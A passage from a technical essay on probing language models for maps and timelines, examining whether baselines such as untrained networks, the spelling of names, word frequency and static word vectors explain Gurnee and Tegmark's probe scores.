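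Hewitt and Liang's control task suggests where the untrained network's accuracy comes from. When Li and colleagues ran it, the probe on the untrained network scored 45.7%, only 2.2 points less than on the real tags. A probe could therefore do almost as well on the real tags just by recognizing words and memorizing their tags. On the trained network, the gap was 24.4 points.

Li and colleagues argue that a good probing method should fail on an untrained network, and they propose one that nearly does. They keep the network frozen, put a short sequence of learned vectors in front of the sentence, and have the network produce the label. This method scored 94.3% on parts of speech with the trained GPT-2 and 13.1% with the untrained one, barely better than always guessing the most common tag. But with the trained network it also scored 74.5% on the control task's random tags, higher than either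 ordinary probe, so it looks like the worst of the three by Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure. A control task and an untrained network can rank the same methods in opposite orders, so a study that reports only one of them gives an incomplete comparison.

### Boards and street maps

*Emergent World Representations* (Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) applies the untrained baseline to something closer to a map, the board in the game Othello. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves and probed it for the state of each square (empty, black or white). A nonlinear probe got about 26% of squares wrong with an untrained network and under 2% wrong with the trained one.

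The 26% error rate is close to what a probe would get from the move list alone. The list shows which squares are occupied, but pieces change color during play. About half the board is full on average, so a probe that identified the occupied squares and guessed their colors would be wrong about a quarter of the time. Training accounts for the further drop in error, which requires tracking captures.

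The other experiment uses real coordinates. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a GPT-2-style network trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consists of an origin token, a destination token, and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". They computed one vector per intersection by averaging the network's activations over routes that passed through it, then fitted a ridge probe to predict latitude and longitude on 80% of the intersections. On the remaining 20%, $R^2$ was 0.988 for both latitude and longitude. For an untrained network of the same design, it was 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude.

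The untrained network probably reaches half the variance because the averaging picks up geography already present in the routes. Training routes start only about nine moves from their destination, so the routes through an intersection mostly begin and end nearby. In the untrained network, each origin and destination has its own random vector, and attention mixes these vectors into later positions. The average for an intersection is therefore roughly a blend of the random vectors of its surroundings, and neighboring intersections have similar blends.

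Gurnee and Tegmark's probe has no such source, because they fed each name to the model alone or after a fixed prompt. The taxi result is therefore a poor guide to what an untrained Llama-2 would score on place names. But it does suggest a risk for future work that represents a place such as Lima by averaging activations over thousands of sentences that mention it, because even an untrained network would then produce something like a record of the words around the name.

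### The missing run on place names

Gurnee and Tegmark report no baseline from an untrained text model, and no one else appears to have published one for their places or historical figures. Their prompts with ten random tokens don't provide this baseline, because a fully trained network processes those tokens. The lower score on these prompts shows that irrelevant context disturbs the trained representation, but it doesn't measure how well the probe could do without a trained representation.

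Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, tested eleven families of models on the world places but didn't include an untrained network either. Even tiny models gave a visible map, and $R^2$ rose steadily with model size. Larger models also have longer vectors, which alone could raise a probe's score. To check this, they lengthened the vectors by joining each one to a copy of itself, and the scores fell slightly.

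Doubling the vector is a weak check because it gives the probe no new features. A ridge probe does best by splitting each coefficient equally between the two copies, which is the same as using the original vector with half the penalty. Untrained networks of each size would be a better control. As with trained models, the larger networks give the probe more distinct features, but these features are random and add no knowledge.

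The missing run, on an untrained Llama-2-7B, should score well below the trained model's 0.88, though perhaps also well above 0. Its predictions should fall near the right region for names that share a telling word with training names, as happened with Polk County, and near the world average for names that share no tokens with them. The overall score would depend on how many names are of each kind. In Barenholtz, averaging Llama-2-7B's *trained* input vectors over each name gives 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death, which is a plausible ceiling for the untrained model. Random token vectors should do worse because they carry information about which tokens two names share, but not about which different tokens are alike.

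The closest control for dates comes from *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). The study searches a model's activations for a single direction that controls whether the model treats a year as past or future. Like a probe, this search could succeed merely because it is flexible, so the study repeats it on OLMo2-7B with random weights. It concludes that the direction in the trained model is "non-trivial". This supports a claim about how a model handles years written as numbers, which is different from the claim that it has a timeline of people and events.

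### Equal scores by different routes

If someone ran the untrained network and it scored 0.5, that wouldn't mean the trained model lacks half of the geography that its score suggests. The untrained network can place Polk County only because the name contains "Iowa's". A trained model may also represent the fact that Polk County is in Iowa, and a probe could use that instead. Both get the county right, and $R^2$ doesn't show which information the probe used.

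Hewitt and Liang argue that training added something useful for part-of-speech tagging to ELMo's second layer, even though the layer beat the untrained version by only 0.3 points, which on its own would suggest that it had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Their control task showed that words are harder to recognize from the second layer than from the untrained version. They reason that the probe must therefore have used something training had added to match the untrained network's tagging accuracy.

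The gain over an untrained network is therefore best read as a minimum estimate of what training contributed. If the trained model scores 0.88 and the untrained one 0.5, shared tokens cannot explain the difference of 0.38, but they may or may not explain the other 0.5 of the trained model's score.

Changing what the probe trains on can reduce the ambiguity. When Zhang and Bowman cut the probe's training data to 10% and then 1%, the trained networks clearly outperformed the untrained ones, which had nearly matched them before. Description length rests on the same idea, that a general feature takes fewer examples to learn than a list of words. For places, a researcher could also score only the test names that share no distinctive token with any training name. An untrained network's representations would not help the probe locate those places, so if a trained model's representations still put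 Reykjavik in the North Atlantic, they must contain something the model learned from text.

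## What the spelling and wording of a name give away

Names can resemble each other without sharing a whole word. A reader who has never heard of Zelenograd may still place it in Eastern Europe, because *-grad* is a Slavic ending for a town. A probe can learn this association from its training data. Suppose the training places include Kaliningrad (about 55° north, 21° east) and Volgograd (49° north, 44° east). The midpoint of their coordinates is less than 600 km from Zelenograd, which is near Moscow. *Name form*, meaning the spelling, subword pieces and descriptive words in a name, can therefore predict the location of a place the model has learned nothing about.

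### Clues in place names

Some clues narrow the location more than others. The ending *-stan* mostly points to Central and South Asia, while *-ville* fits towns in France, the United States and parts of Africa. Generic words reveal the local language, such as *kawa* ("river"), which *Helpful Neighbors* (2022) lists as a common element of Japanese place names. An English generic word can also be a clue if the dataset has far more places of that type in one country. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the United Kingdom had many more railway stations in their world data than any other country, so a name that ends in "station" points to Britain. The strongest clue is the name of the region itself, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

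In *A Stochastic Analysis of the Linguistic Provenance of English Place Names*, Dalvean (2023) tested how well spelling alone identifies where a place name comes from. Each name was described by 263 variables, most of them recording which letter stands in each of the first four and last four positions. Dalvean trained separate classifiers to distinguish 18,799 English names from those of ten other places, including France, Sweden, Wales and ancient Rome. Accents and names of more than one word were removed so that the classifiers couldn't use them as clues. The classifiers averaged 92% accuracy on names held out of training.

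That average overstates how well the classifiers work, because English names greatly outnumber those of the smaller countries. The classifier for Scotland scored 82%, about what always answering "England" would score. The results for Sweden and France are better evidence because each has roughly as many names as England. Those classifiers scored 94% and 91%. But choosing between two countries is much easier than placing a name on a world map.

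### Nationality and era in personal names

Researchers have tested personal names on a harder task with many countries to choose from. Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, compared a simple classifier that counts sequences of one to four letters with GPT-4.1-mini, a language model that received only the name and a list of possible answers. The classifier trained on about 60,000 names. Accuracies are percentages:

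| Choice of answers | Letter sequences | GPT-4.1-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99 nationalities | 48.1 | 75.9 |
| 14 regions | 68.2 | 71.5 |
| 6 continents | 76.7 | 82.6 |

The language model's lead is 28 points for nationalities but only 6 for continents. Letters are therefore most competitive at the coarse sorting that matters most for $R^2$ on a world map. (GPT-4.1-mini's score for regions is oddly low, since anyone who knows a person's nationality also knows the region. Perhaps the boundaries of the 14 regions were unfamiliar.)

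Inoshita attributes GPT-4.1-mini's lead to world knowledge, but part of the lead may come from recognizing individuals, because the names come from a collection built from English Wikipedia. *NameBERT* (Ming, Shi and Hu, 2026) tested a stronger model, GPT-5, on the names of academic authors, most of whom are presumably less famous. GPT-5 chose the right country out of 99 only 58.6% of the time. The comparison is loose, because *NameBERT* inferred nationality from the authors' institutions, but the lower score is what we would expect if recognition had helped GPT-4.1-mini.

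Some naming traditions are easier to identify than others. In *Science and Ethnicity* (2014), a classifier that used letter sequences and sound codes did best on Japanese names and worst on Arabic ones.

Names also indicate when someone lived. Marcus Tullius Cicero has a Roman three-part name, and Blanche of Castile, one of Gurnee and Tegmark's historical figures, has a typically medieval one. Fashions in first names narrow the date further. Ming and colleagues compared the first names of US academic authors with American baby-name records from 1954 to 1999. Paul and George were about as common among the authors as in the records, but Ashley appeared at only 23% of its expected frequency and Brittany at 12%. Many people with these newer names had not yet had time to publish.

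Barenholtz calculated that knowing only whether a historical figure died before 500, between 500 and 1400, or after 1400 gives an $R^2$ of 0.80 for year of death, compared with 0.785 for Llama-2-7B. Neither Barenholtz nor Gurnee and Tegmark measured how reliably the form of a name indicates its era, but a probe that could distinguish ancient, medieval and modern names would score well.

### "Iowa's Dallas County"

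About a quarter of the place names in Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Their probe uses the activation at the last token, so they moved the state or province to the front to keep that token from being the name of a state or country. They couldn't delete it because many of these places are obscure or share their name with others.

This only keeps the state out of the last token's starting vector. In each layer, attention updates the vector at "County" roughly as follows:

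$$h_{\text{County}} \leftarrow h_{\text{County}} + \sum_j \alpha_j V h_j ,$$

where $j$ runs over the tokens up to and including "County", $\alpha_j$ is the weight on each token, and $V$ is a learned matrix. If the weight on "Iowa's" is above zero, information about the state can enter the sum. Training encourages such weights, because the words that follow depend on which Dallas County the text is about. By the middle layers, where the probes do well, the state has had many chances to reach the last token. Godey and colleagues also probed the last token, so their scores on the same places may include the same leak.

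The last token of a place name helps predict the place's coordinates even without attention. Barenholtz probed the token's starting vector, which contains nothing from the rest of the name, and got an $R^2$ of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude with Llama-2-7B. For most names, the probe's only input was the final piece, such as "County" or the end of a longer word. For year of death, the last token gave only 0.31, while averaging the starting vectors of all the tokens gave 0.52, presumably because first names and titles come earlier. These scores don't measure spelling alone, since the starting vectors are trained and the model may have learned that certain pieces occur in similar contexts.

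Averaged word vectors can benefit from region names too. An average ignores word order, so moving "Iowa" to the front doesn't change it, but using the possessive might. Barenholtz kept apostrophes inside words, so he looked up "iowa's" rather than "iowa". If a set of static word vectors has no entry for the possessive, the average leaves out the state's name, which is still available to the transformer.

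Of the GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText vectors that Barenholtz averaged, fastText's predicted the coordinates best, with an $R^2$ of 0.59. Although fastText can build a word's vector from its letter sequences, this result isn't specific evidence about spelling. Barenholtz used a file with one vector per whole word, not the version that fastText's developers release separately as trained with subword information, and left out names with no listed word instead of assembling vectors for them from pieces.

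Explicit region names can't account for most of Llama-2's score. Suppose the probe placed the quarter of entries that contain them perfectly, and that these entries are spread over the world like the rest. The overall $R^2$ is 0.88, so the error, 12% of the total variance, would all fall on the other three quarters. Their $R^2$ would still be $1 - 0.12/0.75$, or 0.84. If name form explains much of the result, it must do so mostly through subtler clues.

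### A baseline made of letters

A researcher can measure those clues by predicting the coordinates from spelling alone:

1. Take the same names and the same split into training and test items, and leave in words like "Iowa's".
2. Mark where each word starts and ends, then count every sequence of one to four characters. "Volgograd" contains *volg*, *ogr* and *grad*, and also *rad* followed by the end marker, which distinguishes an ending from the same letters in the middle of a word. Inoshita's classifier kept up to 50,000 sequences and gave less weight to those found in many names.
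3. Fit a ridge regression from these counts to the coordinates, choosing the penalty $\lambda$ as for the model's probe.
4. Score it on the same test names and report the model's gain, $R^2_{\text{model}} - R^2_{\text{letters}}$.
5. Repeat with counts of the model's own tokens in place of letter sequences.

The token version measures what a probe could learn from the tokens the model receives. The letter version can also use similarities that tokens hide, such as when one name ends in a token for *grad* and another ends in a longer token that contains the same letters.

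Gurnee and Tegmark don't report either baseline, and neither does Barenholtz. The closest published substitute is the average of Llama-2-7B's starting vectors, which accounts for a little over half the variance in the coordinates. If letter counts did about as well, the model's gain over them would be around 0.3 in R².

### Capital letters

Gurnee and Tegmark ran one test that changed the spelling. For some datasets, they wrote every name in capitals to see whether this would hide what the name referred to. The score fell, but they show the result only in plots, without giving the numbers in the text. They attribute the drop to capitals interfering with how the early layers combine tokens into a recognizable name. A familiar word that is normally a single token may be split into several when written in capitals.

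The capitalization test shows that the location information doesn't depend entirely on one set of tokens. It can't show whether that information comes from facts or spelling, because capitalizing a name keeps its letters in the same order, so VOLGOGRAD still ends in GRAD. Gurnee and Tegmark extracted new activations for the capitalized names and probably retrained the probe on them, in which case it could have learned the capitalized endings. A letter-count baseline that ignores case would get the same score on both versions.

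A harder test would train the probe on names in their ordinary spelling and put only the test names in capital letters. A good score would then show that both spellings lead to similar activations. But the activations could still be similar because both encode the name's ending.

### Names that point to the wrong place

Some people's names are spelled in ways that suggest the wrong facts about them. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) used such names to test BERT, an early transformer, on facts about people. BERT correctly predicted that the actor Jean Marais's native language was French, but it predicted Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi and Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, who were also French-speaking actors.

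Poerner and colleagues then removed questions from a larger test of factual knowledge if the names in them could give away the answer. Their first filter removed any question whose answer appeared in the name, such as which company makes the Fiat Multipla. The second applied to people's names and prompted BERT with each part of the name separately. For example, it prompted BERT for the language in which "Jean" is a common name. The filter removed the question if the correct answer was among BERT's top three predictions.

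BERT's accuracy fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after both. When Poerner and colleagues replaced each name with an entity vector, a fixed vector for the identified person or thing, accuracy fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%. The second filter is somewhat unfair to BERT because it selects questions using BERT's associations, but most of the drop came from the first filter, which doesn't involve BERT.

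Birmingham, Alabama, is an obvious example of a transplanted place name but a poor test item. Including the state reveals the answer. Without the state, "Birmingham" usually means the English city, so placing it in England is no mistake. *Coordinates from Context* (2025) resolves the same ambiguity by adding the country to its prompts, but here that would also reveal the answer. Better test items are places whose names are misleading but hardly ambiguous, such as Trelew, an Argentine city with a Welsh name, and Blumenau, a Brazilian city with a German one. Dalvean removed every name found in more than one country, so the 92% average doesn't cover names that settlers copied unchanged.

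A researcher could find more of these items automatically by keeping only the test places that a letter-count baseline misplaces by at least, say, 3,000 km. The language model would almost certainly beat the baseline on these places, because the researcher chose them for the baseline's failures. The more informative results are how close the model's predictions come to the true locations and whether its errors lean towards the places that the spelling suggests. Barenholtz also calls for tests on items whose location or date differs from what their names would suggest.

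Renamed cities offer another comparison, because the place stays the same while the spelling changes. Kinshasa was called Léopoldville until 1966, and Saint Petersburg was Leningrad until 1991. If a probe puts both names of a city in the same spot, spelling is unlikely to explain the prediction. If it puts Léopoldville much closer to France than it puts Kinshasa, the ending *-ville* has probably influenced the prediction.

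A researcher could isolate the effect of name form by making up names in the style of each country, running them through the model and applying a probe trained on real places. The model has no facts to recall about these names, so the probe's success in placing them in the right country would measure how much the model's activations reveal about name form.

*Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records* (2026) replaced each real place name with the invented name "Kolombo" to block recall, so that a language model had to estimate the location from descriptions and coordinates of nearby specimen finds. The placeholder isn't neutral, since it is one letter away from Colombo, the largest city in Sri Lanka. But it couldn't help the model tell one place from another, because every target got the same placeholder.

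### Whether guessing from a name counts

Defenders of the original reading can reply that guessing from a name is legitimate. A person who recognizes *-grad* as Slavic and knows where people speak Slavic languages is using geographical knowledge. Language models have some of this knowledge too. GPT-4.1-mini matched names to nationalities without a probe or any training examples, so it must have learned the connection from text.

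A successful probe doesn't show that the model's activations link *-grad* to Eastern Europe. As with the Iowa counties, the probe can learn the location of *-grad* names from its training coordinates, even if the activations record only the ending. A researcher could test this by removing every name ending in *-grad* from the training data of both the probe and the letter-count baseline. If the probe then places Zelenograd much better than the baseline does, the model's representation must link the name to Eastern Europe in a way that the remaining letters don't.

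Inferring location from spelling requires knowledge about names, not about individual places. Poerner and colleagues argue that a correct answer about Jean Marais isn't good evidence that a model has information about him if "Jean" alone suggests French. A model that relied only on spelling would put Trelew, a city in Argentina, in Wales. The claim that models contain a literal map is about where particular places are, so the evidence for it should show how much better a model does than the names alone would allow.

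## Word frequency, population and fame

English text mentions London far more often than Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, and contains more about people who died in the 1990s than about people who died in the 990s. A text representation can reflect the amount of text about an item as well as its content. If it does, a probe might predict a place's region or a person's century from how well known the place or person is.

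### How mentions shape a vector

Word2Vec starts every word with a vector of small random numbers and adjusts it each time the word occurs. The vector of a word that occurs five times hardly changes, so it stays short, while a word that occurs thousands of times usually gets a longer one. Frequency also affects direction, because common words are adjusted many more times than rare ones, and the two groups end up in somewhat different parts of the space. If most vectors lean in a shared direction, the longer ones extend further along it, and a linear probe can detect that even though it can't compute length itself.

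Frequency also affects how precise a vector is. Suppose each mention gives a noisy reading of a place's typical surroundings, and the vector is the average of $m$ readings. If the real differences between places have variance $s^2$ and the noise in one reading has variance $\sigma^2$, the share of the vectors' variance that reflects real differences is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2/m} .$$

If the noise variance of a single mention is 100 times the real variance, real variance makes up 9% of the total when averaging over 10 mentions, 50% over 100 and 99% over 10,000.

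Transformer inputs also reflect word frequency, because tokenizers tend to keep common words whole and split rare ones into pieces. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, found this pattern for country names. They also found that countries with rarer names have less distinct vectors, and that a name's frequency is closely correlated with the country's GDP. The number of pieces in a name can therefore provide some information about a country's wealth, and so about its region.

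### Confound and moderator

Location can influence a probe's prediction through the number of mentions or through their content:

$$\text{location} \rightarrow \text{number of mentions} \rightarrow \text{vector} \rightarrow \text{prediction}$$

$$\text{location} \rightarrow \text{content of mentions} \rightarrow \text{vector} \rightarrow \text{prediction}$$

Frequency is a confound if it contributes to the probe's score. This can happen only if frequency predicts location among the sampled items and the probe can read frequency from the vectors.

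Frequency is a moderator if it changes how well the second path works. Famous places have more precise vectors, so a probe locates them better. A score of 0.88 on places with well-read Wikipedia pages may therefore not carry over to obscure villages, although this effect doesn't create a false map.

If a linear probe predicted latitude and longitude from only the logarithm of word frequency, its $R^2$ for each coordinate would be about the squared correlation between log frequency and that coordinate, so a correlation of 0.3 would yield only 0.09. Its predictions would also all fall on one straight line across the map, because both coordinates would be linear functions of log frequency. The maps that Gurnee and Tegmark plot look nothing like a line, so frequency can at most have added to their score. Dates lie on a single axis, so frequency is a more serious alternative explanation for a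 probe's success at predicting dates.

### Evidence that frequency is a moderator

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 24 kinds of fact, such as a country's capital or a company's headquarters. For each kind, they used eight examples to estimate one linear function that turns the model's activation for the subject (France) into its activation for the answer (Paris). They then used the function to edit a subject's activation and counted how often the model's answer changed to the intended one.

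Merullo and colleagues report that the success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and answer appeared in the same stretch of training text, but only at 0.66 with mentions of the subject and 0.59 with mentions of the answer. The edits worked almost perfectly once the pairs had averaged about 1,000 joint appearances for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. They tested the OLMo models at several points in training and found that it didn't matter how early a model reached the threshold.

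Fame therefore matters less than how often a subject is mentioned together with the answer. Text often names a town's country but rarely gives its latitude. If the pattern holds for places, a model should form a linear representation of a town's country well before it forms one of the town's more precise position. This is an extrapolation, because the study compares whole kinds of fact, which differ in more than frequency.

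Merullo and colleagues also trained a regression to predict how often an answer appears in the training text from such scores. For kinds of fact the regression wasn't trained on, its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. A model's activations therefore contain some information about frequency, although this doesn't show that a linear probe for coordinates would pick it up.

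Godey and colleagues tested whether a probe's errors on Gurnee and Tegmark's world places were related to word frequency. They searched 3.5 million samples from the Pile, the Pythia models' training text, and found 15 million mentions of country names. They didn't count mentions of the places themselves because too many names are ambiguous (Fully, for example, is a town in Switzerland). The probe's errors were somewhat smaller in countries that the text mentions more often, but the correlation was mild, and for the smallest model it wasn't statistically significant. A place's own population had no correlation with the error.

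They also found that larger models have more unequal errors across countries, and concluded that scale can amplify geographical bias. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income and which depends on relative differences. If the errors in two countries fall from 10 and 20 to 2 and 8, the coefficient by their formula rises from 0.33 to 0.60, even though both errors fell and the gap between them shrank. The average error in their results fell on every continent, so the finding is compatible with better predictions everywhere.

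Two comparisons suggest that models score better on items mentioned more often in their training text. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that Llama-2 beats Pythia by so much because it trained on about 2 trillion tokens, against 300 billion for Pythia, which would mean many more mentions of most places. Barenholtz scored items that have a vector in Wikipedia2Vec separately from those that don't. Wikipedia2Vec is a set of entity vectors learned partly from links to Wikipedia articles, so items without a vector are probably less linked and less well known. Llama-2-7B scored about 0.90 on places with a vector and 0.70 on the rest.

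For historical figures, the scores were 0.82 for those with an entity vector and 0.68 for those without. Much of this gap arises because the death years of the figures without a vector are less spread out, with a standard deviation of 396 years instead of 482, and the same error produces a lower $R^2$ when the variance is smaller. With the same error and the wider spread, their score would have been about 0.78.

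### Whether frequency follows location

There is good evidence that larger places appear more often in text. Louwerse and Zwaan predicted that "cities that are populated more are debated more" and estimated the populations of 50 US cities from how often newspapers named them. They report that both these estimates and their estimates of location were similar to those of human participants. The population estimates used word counts and the location estimates used word vectors, so the study doesn't show that the vectors encode population.

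Günther and Rinaldi (2022), in *Language statistics as a window into mental representations*, extended the result to the 40 largest cities in each of Britain, France, Germany and Italy. On logarithmic scales the slope was 1.21, so a city with twice the population had about 2.3 times as many mentions. For European countries the slope was only 0.28, and Vatican City had far more mentions than its population would predict. They argue that how often people write about something depends on how relevant it is to them, which often correlates with its size. For body parts, whose size is a poor guide to their relevance, they found no relation between surface area and frequency. Controlling for population therefore does not fully control for fame.

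A link between population and word frequency confounds claims about location only if population also predicts location. Eight of the 50 cities in Louwerse and Zwaan's table have over a million people. New York, Philadelphia, Chicago and Detroit are in the north-east, while Los Angeles, San Diego, Dallas and Houston are further south and west, so knowing that a city in the table is large would hardly help to locate it.

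For the world places, the closest published check is by Godey and colleagues. They found that the number of times the text names a country rose with latitude, although the correlation just missed significance ($p = 0.06$), and did not correlate with longitude. This suggests that frequency explains little of the map, but a correlation detects only straight-line relations. English text often mentions the United States, Britain and Australia, which lie in the west, middle and east of a world map, so their effects on a correlation with longitude could largely cancel out. A more flexible probe could still learn that rarely mentioned places tend to be elsewhere.

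### How the choice of items changes the link

Gurnee and Tegmark's choice of items can weaken a fame shortcut or create one. Their minimum of 5,000 page views over 2018 to 2020 is fewer than five a day. Excluding the most obscure places leaves less variation in fame for a probe to use, but it also raises the score, because the model has probably barely encountered those places.

The page views are from English Wikipedia, and English speakers read more about English-speaking countries. In a hypothetical list of four towns, a large English town gets 400,000 views, a small English town 9,000, a large town in Chad 30,000 and a small town in Chad 700. Town size does not help predict the country in this list. If the filter removes only the small town in Chad, the only small town left is English. Filtering on views, which reflect both importance and language, has therefore made small size a clue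 to location.

The surplus of British railway stations has a similar effect. Most stations are minor places with little text about them, and the first principal components of Llama-2's activations mainly separate types of item. A probe could therefore learn to place obscure transport buildings near 53 degrees north and 2 degrees west, even when the name doesn't include "station". Using an equal number of each type of item per country would remove this clue, while raising the page-view threshold would only weaken it.

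The US dataset is less exposed to differences between languages. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped cities with fewer than 500 people. They also removed repeated county and city names (there are 31 Washington Counties), keeping a duplicate only if it had at least twice the population of the next largest place with that name. They attribute the low scores on New York City to the obscurity of its schools, bridges and churches. That is plausible, but information about the country also can't improve a probe's score within New York, so the low scores don't isolate the effect of fame.

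For historical figures, the limit of 350 people per decade keeps recent centuries from dominating the dataset, but it only takes effect in decades with enough recorded people. From the counts in Barenholtz, the data contain about 350 people per decade between 1600 and 1814 but only about 33 per decade before 1150. The early decades include nearly everyone available, while later ones include only the best known of a much larger number. A person's obscurity can therefore hint at an early death date. Text already tends to contain more about recent people, so the limit may have strengthened a fame shortcut while making the dates more balanced.

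Gurnee and Tegmark ranked people by their entry number in Wikidata, a public database that numbers its entries roughly in order of creation. This is a crude measure of fame, because people added early are usually but not always famous. The noise makes the selection less strict and probably weakens the shortcut somewhat.

### Controls for frequency

The simplest control is to predict the coordinates or dates without the text representations, using the logarithm of each item's number of mentions, page views, population and the number of tokens in the name. The model should be flexible enough to fit nonlinear relationships. If it scored 0.05 on the same test items, these variables could contribute little by themselves. If it scored 0.40 on year of death, the researcher would have to show how much the text representations add. Neither Gurnee and Tegmark nor Barenholtz reports such a baseline.

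Some place names, such as "Fully", are also ordinary words, which makes mentions of the place hard to count. One solution is to count a name only when the place's country appears nearby. Merullo and colleagues released a search tool that could do this for models with public training data.

*Partial correlation* removes the straight-line effect of frequency from an existing result. Let $x$ be the predicted latitude, $y$ the true latitude and $f$ the logarithm of frequency. Then

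$$r_{xy \cdot f} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xf}\, r_{yf}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xf}^2)(1 - r_{yf}^2)}} .$$

If predictions correlate with the truth at 0.6, and both correlate with frequency at 0.5, the partial correlation controlling for frequency is $(0.6 - 0.25)/0.75$, or about 0.47. Frequency accounts for some of the agreement, but most of it remains. If the original correlation had been 0.25, the partial correlation would have been 0.

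Errors in the frequency count weaken the correction. If half the variance in $f$ is noise from ambiguous names, both correlations with frequency drop from 0.5 to 0.35 and the partial correlation is 0.54, so more than half of the needed correction is missing. Partial correlation also doesn't show whether fame moderates the relationship, because it gives one figure for famous and obscure items together.

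Matching handles both problems better. To remove the confound, a researcher can sort places into frequency bands and draw the same number from each region within every band. Frequency then carries no information about region, so any remaining success must come from something else. Because the regional mix is the same in every band, comparing scores between bands shows how frequency moderates them. Matching does shrink the dataset, because some regions have few places in the highest bands.

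Frequency also matters when researchers delete part of a representation to see what the probe depends on. Barenholtz removed the directions spanned by various categories of words, such as country names, from averaged GloVe vectors. He repeated each deletion with 200 random sets of words, matched to the category on number of words, frequency, vector length and usual capitalization. Deleting words about culture and language lowered $R^2$ for latitude by 0.019, about the same as the 0.020 drop from deleting the matched random sets.

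### Probing for population

If vectors carry fame, a probe should be able to predict population from them, yet published results disagree. Liétard and colleagues probed the same 3,527 cities for population as for location. They again used error reduction, the share of the shuffled-target error that the probe eliminates, but with squared errors:

| Items | Probe | Word2Vec | Five transformers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
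| 3,527 cities | Linear | 0.63 | 0.40 to 0.55 |
| 3,527 cities | Nonlinear | 0.51 | 0.62 to 0.71 |
| 249 countries | Linear | −0.24 | 0.08 to 0.37 |
| 249 countries | Nonlinear | 0.62 | 0.51 to 0.63 |

Barenholtz found the opposite in the first version of his paper. Using 100 cities, 80 of them for training, he got an $R^2$ for log population of about −1.8 with Word2Vec and −3.0 with GloVe. He presented this as a negative control, a target on which the probe should fail, to show that static word vectors don't predict arbitrary targets.

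Part of the disagreement comes from the scores, because a probe trained on shuffled answers can do much worse than guessing the mean. Error reduction and $R^2$ are related by

$$R^2 = 1 - (1 - \text{error reduction})(1 - R^2_{\text{shuffled}}) .$$

With about 2,800 training cities and 300 numbers per vector, even an unpenalized probe scores only about −0.12 on shuffled answers, so Word2Vec's 0.63 corresponds to an $R^2$ of roughly 0.6. The choice of scores therefore can't explain a result of −1.8. Liétard and colleagues also seem to have used raw population counts. If so, a few giant cities dominate the squared error, and their probes may mostly have learned to recognize places like Shanghai.

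Sample size explains more. In Liétard and colleagues' results, the linear score for Word2Vec is 0.63 on cities but −0.24 on the much smaller set of countries. The nonlinear probe still scores 0.62 on countries, so the embeddings still contain the information.

Chance fitting gave a score of only −0.37 in the earlier example of 80 training cities and 300 equally variable numbers. But word vectors have most of their variance in fewer directions, and chance fitting lowers the score most when the number of useful directions is only slightly larger than the number of training items. The formula from that example gives −1.8 for 125 directions and −3.0 for about 108. A strong enough ridge penalty would have brought both scores close to 0. With only 20 test cities, a few bad predictions can also change the score a lot.

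A missing intercept is another possible cause. An intercept is a constant that lets the probe start from the average answer. The current version of Barenholtz's paper states that all its results use one, but that version no longer includes the population test. Suppose the logarithms of population average 6.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Without an intercept, a penalty that shrinks every prediction by 10% would make each one about 0.65 too low, and a probe that otherwise guessed the mean would score −2.6. The effect on coordinates would be smaller because they vary much more relative to their averages.

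Whatever its cause, the failure to predict population is weak evidence about the vectors. A negative control needs a target that the vectors don't contain, and the larger sample shows that they do contain information about population. Even if they didn't, the failure wouldn't rule out a regional shortcut for the coordinates, because every region has large and small cities. The ISO country codes in Gupta and colleagues' study are a better negative control. The same method succeeded on telephone codes for the same countries, so a lack of training data can't explain a failure on ISO codes.

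## How far static word vectors get on the same items

The controls so far contain almost no information about particular places that a model could learn from text. A language model that beat all of them would have learned something about places from its training text, but perhaps only which words tend to occur near which names. Static word vectors are the most informative baseline because they contain these word associations and little else, and they do no computation on a name in context.

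GloVe fits its word vectors so that the dot product of any two approximates the logarithm of how often the two words occur near each other, apart from a constant for each word. The average of the vectors for "Dallas" and "County" is the same whether the county is in Iowa or Texas. A transformer, however, can use the surrounding words to identify which county is meant and then draw on whatever its weights contain about that county.

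In an early comparison by Liétard and colleagues, Word2Vec located cities about as well as BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Nonlinear probes trained to predict whether two countries share a border scored 84.9% with Word2Vec and between 80.8% and 87.3% with the five transformers. But the smallest Llama-2 model is about 20 times the size of the largest transformer in that comparison, so static vectors might not match Llama-2.

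### About half the variance

Barenholtz ran the comparison on the world places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark released. He kept their split into training and test items and their type of probe, and replaced only the activations. Each name became the average of its words' vectors. The table gives $R^2$ on the test items, of which there are about 6,900 places and 7,300 people:

| Vectors | Latitude | Longitude | Both coordinates | Year of death | Names covered (places / people) |
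| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe | 0.469 | 0.526 | 0.497 | 0.496 | 85% / 98% |
| Word2Vec | 0.547 | 0.573 | 0.560 | 0.421 | 88% / 97% |
| fastText | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.590 | 0.574 | 92% / 98% |
| Llama-2-7B | | | 0.881 | 0.785 | all |

Static word vectors reach 56% to 67% of Llama-2-7B's score on places and 54% to 73% of its score on year of death.

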